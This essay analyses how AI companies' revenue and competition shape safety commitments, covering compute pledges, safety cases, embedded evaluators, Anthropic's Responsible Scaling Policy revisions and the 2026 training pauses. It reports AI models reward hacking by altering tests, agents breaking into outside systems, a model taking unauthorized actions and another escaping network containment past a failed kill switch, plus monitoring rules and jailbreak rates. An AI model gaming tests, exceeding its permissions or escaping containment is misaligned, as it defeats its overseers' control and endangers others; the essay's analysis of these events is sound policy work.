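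The team lasted ten months. Both its leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining work into other groups. Leike wrote that his team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported a few days later that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and its share never came close to 20 percent. These people also said nobody had told the team how the company would calculate that figure.

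The wording allowed very different readings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100,000 chips when it promises a team 20 percent of them over four years. That could mean 20,000 chips for the whole four years, or 20,000 divided across the four years, which is 5,000 at a time. If the company later owns 400,000 chips, the team would have 5 percent of them under the first reading and 1.25 percent under the second.

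Even a clear promise of chips would have been vulnerable, because the same chips can train and run the models that customers pay for. If each of those 20,000 chips could earn $20,000 a year, keeping the promise would cost $400 million a year. If demand doubled what a chip could earn, it would cost $800 million. The cost therefore rises when business is good and everybody in the company wants more chips. Managers can also break the promise gradually, because each refused request looks like ordinary budgeting and customers can't see the refusals.

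Company politics may also explain why the team went short of chips. Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and lost influence when Altman returned within days. A team whose leader had fallen out with the chief executive might have gone short in any case. But Leike described months of difficulty, and a shortage of chips would have made it easy to cut his team's share. OpenAI dropped the promise with more than three years still to run.

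Engineers are another scarce input. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. This is a real sacrifice, and a headcount is easier to verify than a percentage of an undefined total. The move will be worth much less if those employees return to their old teams in the spring.

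### Safety cases

OpenAI has since proposed protecting safety work in a different way, by making it a condition of continuing development. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading-edge training run based on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving set goals. It described full safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by November the company also required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

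A safety case could change who suffers from a shortage of testing time. In an ordinary test, if testers run out of time before finding a danger, the release goes ahead. With a safety case, an unfinished argument would delay the release, so the company would have a commercial reason to give its testers more people and chips. That only works if somebody can reject a weak argument. So far OpenAI both writes the case and judges it, which makes the role of outside testers more important.

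### Who tests from outside?

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Altman responded the same day by promising them "employee-like access" to OpenAI, so rivalry seems to have produced OpenAI's promise. These embedded evaluators would work inside the companies, observe models during training and talk to staff.

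| Evaluator | Staff and time | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; access meant to be permanent | Models and internal tools, with access like an employee's | Its risk assessments, with some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models undermine human control, within an agreed scope | Two reports, with redactions |
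| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Terms agreed for each assessment |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | One report, covering released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | An ongoing collaboration | The internal workings of models | Findings as the work proceeds; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

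Anthropic began carrying out its promise in October by giving METR's staff company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

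OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the pilot's four groups on November 16. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the four groups, likewise says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused.

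The groups won some protections. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before publishing anything it learns from a conversation with an employee, but it can tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm.

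Apollo complained within three weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had limited the assignment to "one part of one model's training", which might prevent any firm conclusion. OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Whichever account is right, OpenAI has narrowed Altman's promise, at least for now. It plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027, which could restore some of what is missing.

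The restriction on unreleased models may matter most. Transluce can study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but can publish nothing about it. The public would therefore learn nothing from this work about the stage when Apollo thinks some of the worst risks may appear. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before outsiders publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this as one of seven principles. Security researchers often give software companies time to fix flaws too, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers.

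Funding is a separate difficulty. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing. Small nonprofits can't work unpaid on every release by every company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. For Anthropic, that averages at least $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of its annualized revenue in the third quarter. Evaluation therefore costs little for a company of this size, unless the evaluators find a reason to delay something.

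Accenture is also an awkward choice because it earns fees by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced plans to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Accenture might hesitate to publish a finding that put its clients off AI. But it knows what those clients worry about, so it should be good at the tests they already want.

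### Could companies compete on safety scores?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has always wanted to get AI companies to compete on safety. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares models on safety, covering 17 benchmarks and 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that companies can't train on them, and collects new attacks through public contests. The latest contest offers $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

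Companies already compete on some safety test results. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it advertised the model as harder to trick with prompt injection than any other leading model, citing a benchmark that Gray Swan developed and ran.

Tests for reward hacking are another promising candidate. Reward hacking is when an agent exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task, for example by altering the tests that its code is supposed to pass. Gray Swan classes it under loss of control, one of its catastrophic risks, but a customer who pays for working software has an immediate reason to care. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше,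 ніж конкуренти* (2026). Press coverage such as Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) has credited OpenAI and Anthropic with the good results, and sales teams can use that publicity.

Buyers should still compare models, not just companies. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 percent of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low score shows only that a model seldom cheated in Gray Swan's 25 scenarios. The model may have behaved well because it recognized the test, which is partly why evaluators want to see training records.

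Scores for chemical and biological safeguards are less likely to win customers. Gray Swan's testers got past the chemical safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4 percent of attempts, and those of Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7 percent. If attempts were independent, which they aren't quite, somebody who tried a hundred times would have about a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, and over 99 percent against Neon. Both companies would need much lower rates to stop a patient attacker, but few customers would pay extra for that improvement.

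## What became of promises to stop development?

A failed safety test matters little if the company hasn't decided what to do about it. In an if-then promise, the company decides in advance. It names a dangerous ability, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon, a test that would detect it, and the safeguards that a model with this ability would need. If the model is ready before the safeguards are, the company pauses until the safeguards are ready.

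Anthropic (2023) followed this pattern in version 1.0 of its RSP. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and placed Claude 2 at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without help. Anthropic had to protect such a model's weights against theft by criminals and terrorists before training it, and could sell it only if leading experts attacked its safeguards and failed to extract seriously dangerous help.

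A model in training can pass a dangerous level between two tests, so Anthropic left a margin. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and it aimed to set its warning threshold at about a sixth of the level it considered dangerous. Suppose the danger begins at 600 units of effective compute, which puts the threshold at 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, and its next test would come at 396, well below 600.

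If the tests raised an alarm and the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause training and investigate. If the tests had been too sensitive, it could resume after writing better ones. If the danger was real, it had to wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock away the weights and consider deleting them. If a model already on sale proved more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers.

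Anthropic made an unusually specific promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. But Anthropic itself would judge whether an alarm was too sensitive, and its board could change the policy.

### Why a pause costs so much

Anthropic said existing customers would keep their current models during a pause, so its revenue wouldn't disappear immediately. The losses would build up as rivals released better models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells $5 billion a month and loses another 2 percent of that business each month it pauses. It loses $100 million in the first month, $200 million in the second and so on. A six-month pause costs $2.1 billion in total and a one-year pause costs $7.8 billion, nearly four times as much, even before counting customers who never come back.

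Anthropic would be especially exposed to losses if it paused development, because most of its revenue comes from metered usage and a business can often send its next request to a different model without cancelling anything. Google, by contrast, would still sell search ads if it stopped improving Gemini for a year. Anthropic could use some of the chips freed by a pause to serve customers, but it would still have to pay its computing bills.

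In 2023 Anthropic foresaw part of this problem and promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. By October 2024, in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it promised only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses". This was much weaker preparation, since warning colleagues about a pause doesn't provide the money for one.

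### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

| Version of the RSP | When Anthropic would pause | What it would do about careless rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities | Hold to its own standard, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | When a model in training needed security that was not yet in place | Might lower its required safeguards and say so publicly |
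| 3.0 (February 2026) | In two situations that depend on competitors | Follow its own plans, and recommend stricter measures for the whole industry |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | In the same two situations; it would "strongly consider" pausing in others | Same as in 3.0 |

Anthropic changed its position on rivals long before it changed its promise to pause. In a footnote to version 1.0, it wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", explaining that it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. The only exception it described was an emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reversed this position in another footnote, writing that if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".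 In that case, it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter in requiring the company to show that a model was comfortably below the danger level, and to treat it as dangerous if it couldn't. But Anthropic also replaced its fixed tests with more flexible ones and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, explaining that frequent deadlines had crowded out better testing. In March 2025, with version 2.1, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before reaching the previous one, which left the safeguards required by the if-then rule for ASL-4 unsettled.

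The ASL-3 rule did have an effect. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, including filters that block dangerous biological and chemical requests, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The filters were ready, so no pause was necessary. Eight days earlier, however, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had removed attacks by sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that stolen weights weren't the main danger at this level. That may be right, but a company under pressure to release a model would have good reason to find the argument convincing.

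On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the pause promise. Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum the same day, but the Pentagon's demands concerned usage limits, and a full rewrite must have been under way for some time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from the measures it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

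An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the commitment to pause development. It mainly concerns "highly capable" models, which could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at this level has good safeguards, Anthropic will delay development until its own are at least as good. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so but won't necessarily delay development.

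These conditions limit the obligation to cases where a pause would cost the least revenue. A company with a clear lead can wait without losing many customers, and a company whose competitors are all careful faces less competitive pressure. The appendix does not require a pause when a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the most likely situation and the one in which the old promise would have cost the most.

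Readers noticed that Anthropic seemed to have ruled out pausing outside the listed cases. Anthropic (2026) responded in April with version 3.1, which clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in such cases. Any company is free to pause, though, so this mostly states Anthropic's attitude and commits it to little.

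### What replaced the pause

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, safeguards and research. One goal is to keep central records of all important AI development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble. Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments", but it grades its progress publicly and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. By April it had met two goals, one of which was to launch ambitious security research projects.

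Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report is supposed to cover the models' abilities, the safeguards and the remaining danger, and to explain why the benefits justify that danger. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the danger anyway, the report must be approved by its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) decide whether to approve it.

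Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the company has cut so much from the public version that an outsider couldn't judge the conclusions. In April 2026, with version 3.2, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. The reviewers may criticize the company publicly but can't stop a release.

Anthropic's obligations may therefore depend on how it defines "highly capable". Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic clarified in July that steady progress doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help, because it thinks the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration. It has warned investors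 that it could soon cross this threshold.

### Was Anthropic right to change it?

Anthropic's main argument is about collective action. The danger depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast AI develops. The careful company would also lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic (2026) adds in its announcement of version 3.0 that its tests were ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models have appeared. Ambiguous results were unlikely to persuade governments to act, and Washington had turned against regulation.

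Some of the future safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible". To its credit, Anthropic admitted the difficulty rather than defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them.

Holden Karnofsky complained that the old policy put staff under great pressure to declare models harmless. His argument is stronger than it may first appear, because the more a pause would hurt a company, the more the company gains from a reassuring test result. A promise with milder consequences might therefore produce more honest testing. But an honest risk report protects people only if somebody acts on it, and version 3.0 mostly leaves Anthropic to decide whether to act.

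Critics reply that Anthropic had presented the policy as binding. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, titled an October 2023 essay "RSPs are pauses done right". In version 2.2, Anthropic still described the RSP as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, likewise describes the original policy as a commitment to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

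Anthropic can fairly answer that it always called the RSP a living document and had warned about competitors in a footnote since 2024. But in 2023 it had said it expected most updates to be incremental. The critics' complaint closely resembles the time inconsistency problem Kydland and Prescott described, because people had already acted on the promise when Anthropic withdrew it.

The collective action argument doesn't rule out revenue as an explanation, because competition hurts a paused company partly by taking its customers, and with them the money that pays for its research. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it said their behavior was no excuse. By the time it replaced its promise, its revenue had grown enormously and its models had come much closer to the thresholds. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", which means that keeping the promise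 had never required a long pause.

### Rival clauses at the other companies

In Seoul, all five companies promised not to develop or deploy models with intolerable risks. The promise had no exception for cases where competitors were careless, but the companies have since added several such exceptions in their own frameworks.

OpenAI added its exception in April 2025, six months after Anthropic's footnote. It said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised not to meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's footnote, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

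Google said in May 2024 that it might pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In its February 2025 revision, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. It did not require itself to announce when it was relying on this exception.

Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack if Meta couldn't reduce the risk. If a competitor's model already gave attackers the same help, Meta's model might no longer meet that condition, and Meta could continue developing it without invoking an exception.

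xAI has less need for such a clause. In its August 2025 framework it said it might temporarily shut down a system if it learned of an imminent threat, but it made no firm promise to stop developing models.

Competition explains these clauses better than the companies' revenue does. None of the companies wants to fall behind in AI, even if it could pay its bills for years without a new model. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they could afford a pause more easily than Anthropic, yet they gave themselves at least as much room to avoid one.

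### The pauses of 2026

In the few months after mid-2026, OpenAI paused twice and Anthropic once. Until then, leading AI companies had seemed unwilling to accept a costly pause.

OpenAI first paused some of its development work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It was also worried about Astra, then an unreleased model, which it determined on August 7 might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the pauses. Right after the break-in, OpenAI halted research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then restored them one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run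 remained on hold while it looked for stronger evidence that its models were behaving as intended.

Sam Altman presented this as keeping an old promise. According to the Inquirer, he said OpenAI had always planned to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The company's April 2025 framework did call for it to halt development of a model with critical abilities until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI let some of Astra's training and tests continue where they met its strictest security rules, and kept many others paused until it could move them to safer systems. Whether that fulfilled the promise depends on whether the new rules were good enough, and OpenAI made that judgment itself.

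OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. It did estimate that its new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it watches, though this varies a good deal. If the system raises a serious alarm, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and otherwise they are supposed to pause the run, as Fortune (2026) also reported. This is an if-then promise on a very small scale, since OpenAI can keep it often and each pause costs little.

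OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Customers had to wait for Astra, but there is no sign that anyone lost access to existing products. OpenAI's revenue still rose by about half in the third quarter, although it might have risen more without the delays.

Anthropic at first took the opposite position. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had pointed to a 186-page risk report days before OpenAI's announcement and argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was actually stopping.

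On September 1 Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning tasks on unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorized actions during security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of those models and briefly stopped its own. Most training had resumed by September, but some tasks were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams had paused new features. That was a commercial sacrifice, but the transfers began in April, so the July incidents can't have prompted all of them.

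OpenAI's second pause began on September 20, after an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had also failed. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1. The escape came so soon after the August changes that it suggests two weeks hadn't been long enough to fix the problem.

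### Do short pauses protect revenue?

All three pauses may have been good business. With the invented figures above, two weeks without progress would cost well under $100 million in lost sales. Another break-in could cost far more in lawsuits, damage to the company's own systems and lost contracts, because a bank won't trust an AI agent that attacks other companies' computers. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares, and investors would want evidence that management could control its models.

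A pause after an incident can also end once the company fixes the fault, but the pause promised in 2023 had no such limit. If Anthropic had needed a scientific breakthrough to prove a model safe, it might have waited for years, with the cost growing faster every month.

OpenAI's hold on its largest training run fits this explanation less well. The company tied the restart to evidence about the models' behavior and gave no date, so it accepted an open-ended delay, at least for a while. It is unclear how long the delay lasted, but by November OpenAI had arranged for METR to assess its largest reinforcement learning run. Conviction and staff pressure probably contributed too. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic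 pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter.

Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". The companies decided for themselves when to stop and when to restart. Outsiders couldn't have predicted either decision from the companies' published policies, or checked how much work had stopped.

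### Slowing down together

The letter's signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it within hours. Anthropic has since called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and Amodei argued for pacing in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI said it would seek international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

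A joint slowdown would cost each company much less than pausing alone. In the invented example, the company loses 2 percent of its business each month because rivals keep improving. If the rivals also stop, most of those customers have no better product to switch to. This helps explain why Anthropic can support a general slowdown while Mowshowitz finds in its prospectus that it won't slow frontier development alone. The two positions are consistent, but because Anthropic won't slow down alone, supporting a general slowdown costs it little revenue until somebody builds a mechanism to coordinate one. Nolan describes both companies as trying to look careful without slowing so much that customers defect to a more capable rival.

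Some customers object even to a shared slowdown. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders made an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption to let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't have to wait for one.

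The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements don't prove one. But the subscribers have a real interest at stake, because companies that agree to delay better products can keep charging for the old ones. Legal risk usually gives a company a reason to keep its safety promises, but in this suit a promise to slow down together could itself lead to damages.

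Anthropic has nevertheless slowed one part of its work unilaterally. Around the time it went public, it postponed pretraining its next frontier model, the main stage in which a model learns from text, until January 2027. Gangwar put the delay at six weeks or more. This goes further than investors would have expected from the prospectus, and it affects a model that hadn't yet caused an incident. Anthropic loses little revenue immediately because a model goes on sale months after pretraining starts, and it can keep improving and selling its existing models in the meantime. It will lose sales later if a rival's next model reaches customers first.

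## When does holding back a model help sales?

Pausing training delays a company's next product, but a company with a finished model can still decide who uses it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company initially withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019 because it feared misuse. It instead published a version 8 percent of the full size, followed a few months later by one about a quarter of the size, according to MIT Technology Review. It released a half-size version in August and the full model in November.

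*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that a staged release leaves time between versions to study risks and benefits as the models grow. By November 2019 other groups had released larger models, so withholding GPT-2 no longer protected much. OpenAI completed the staged release anyway to give future developers a test case. It had nothing to sell, so the nine-month delay cost it almost no revenue.

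In June 2020, OpenAI launched an API to sell access to GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. It never published the weights, and until November 2021 it admitted only customers it picked from a waiting list. OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access rather than publishing the model. Sales would pay for research, few customers could run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse of a model on its own servers but could not take back a published one. The waiting list may have reduced early sales, but keeping the weights private made the business possible.

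### Why hosting a model serves both purposes

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, add a filter overnight, or withdraw the model. It can also count tokens for billing and prevent customers from running a copy without paying. The company therefore already needs much of the equipment for enforcing a usage policy, which keeps C, the cost of compliance in the earlier formula, low.

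Rivals can still copy some of a hosted model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on a large number of its answers. *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an essay in the business newsletter Stratechery, quotes Anthropic's accusation that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic worries that the copies will lack its safeguards. The copies can also undercut its prices, so a filter that blocks distillation protects both the public and Anthropic's profit margin.

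Anthropic went further when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It disclosed that it would make the model less effective, without telling the user, when someone tried to use it to develop a competing frontier model. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and said it didn't want to speed up developers whose safeguards might be weaker. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes how the company then backed down on the secrecy. Fable now hands such requests to an older model and tells the user. The hidden restriction would have hurt Anthropic's competitors, but it would also have given customers reason to doubt that they were getting the model they had paid for.

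### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it did not plan to sell to the general public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

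Anthropic said it restricted access because models with these abilities would soon spread, and defenders needed time to repair important software first. Project Glasswing gave them that head start. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and several security companies. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that by June the program had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries.

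Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6, then its best generally available model. Anthropic's annualized revenue had just passed $30 billion, so $100 million was little more than a day's sales. The credits also cost the company less than their face value, because list prices include a profit.

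### Marketing, caution or a shortage of servers?

Sceptics saw the announcement as an advertisement, since a company's fear of releasing its software makes the software sound powerful. Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* pointed out that the announcement came while Anthropic was reportedly discussing its share offering. Stratechery called the company's approach "disaster-porn-as-marketing-tool" and compared it to the boy who cried wolf, but added that the wolf does eventually come in the story, and supported using Mythos to repair software.

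The flaws are good evidence that the danger was more than advertising, because the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux patched the ones that Anthropic described publicly. Quartz also noted that Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase were using the model in their own security work. Anthropic may still have welcomed the publicity, since a truthful warning can also help sell a product.

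The objection that Anthropic held Mythos back because it lacked computing capacity is harder to answer. Anthropic called Mythos "a large, compute-intensive model" in a draft blog post it accidentally made public before the launch, and said the model would have to become "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Information. The Decoder reported that in the drafts Anthropic also warned of the model's hacking abilities and planned to begin with a small group of customers testing its uses in cybersecurity. Both reasons were therefore in the drafts before anyone could have accused Anthropic of inventing one to hide the other.

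Anthropic was short of servers that spring. In late April Fortune (2026) described a series of outages and limits on use at peak hours. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that some sceptics thought the company held Mythos back because it couldn't handle the demand, while Anthropic maintained that safety was its only motive.

Restricting Mythos cost Anthropic less if it was short of computing power. Suppose one server can produce 5 million output tokens an hour with Opus, which sold at $25 per million, or 1 million an hour with Mythos, at $125 per million (the speeds are invented). The server earns $125 an hour either way. If every server was already busy, selling Mythos to everybody would mostly have displaced other sales, so Anthropic gave up little by waiting. Releasing the model might even have lost money, because subscribers pay a fixed monthly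 fee however much computing they use.

But limited capacity doesn't explain who got access. A company that only wanted to ration a scarce product would have raised the price and served the customers who paid most. Anthropic instead gave scarce computing to open-source maintainers who could pay very little. The server shortage meant that restricting access lost little revenue for a couple of months, which is probably why the restriction was so easy to announce. Choosing defenders over the highest bidders still looks like a safety decision that also brought good publicity.

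### General sale and a sudden shutdown

The restriction lasted nine weeks. On June 9 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale at $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. The launch came just over a week after the company had filed confidentially for its share offering (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic attributed the release to better safeguards. Fable 5 uses classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests, and flagged requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, only to Glasswing partners.

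This technically kept the April promise, since Anthropic had said only that Mythos Preview itself would not go on general sale. It had also said that it eventually wanted everyone to be able to use models of that class safely. Whether nine weeks was long enough depends on how well the classifiers work. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for a reward found no universal jailbreak (a trick that unlocks a range of forbidden answers). However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

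The lower price suggests that Anthropic had made the model cheaper to run, as its leaked drafts said it must. Better safeguards and lower costs arrived together, so the release date doesn't show which one the company had been waiting for. The terms of access are more informative. Customers who paid by the token could use Fable 5 without a time limit, while subscribers were to lose it after two weeks unless they bought credits, and Anthropic gave capacity as the reason. The blocks on hacking and most biology requests applied to both groups, however much they paid. Those blocks saved very little computing and annoyed some legitimate customers, so safety explains them much better than capacity does.

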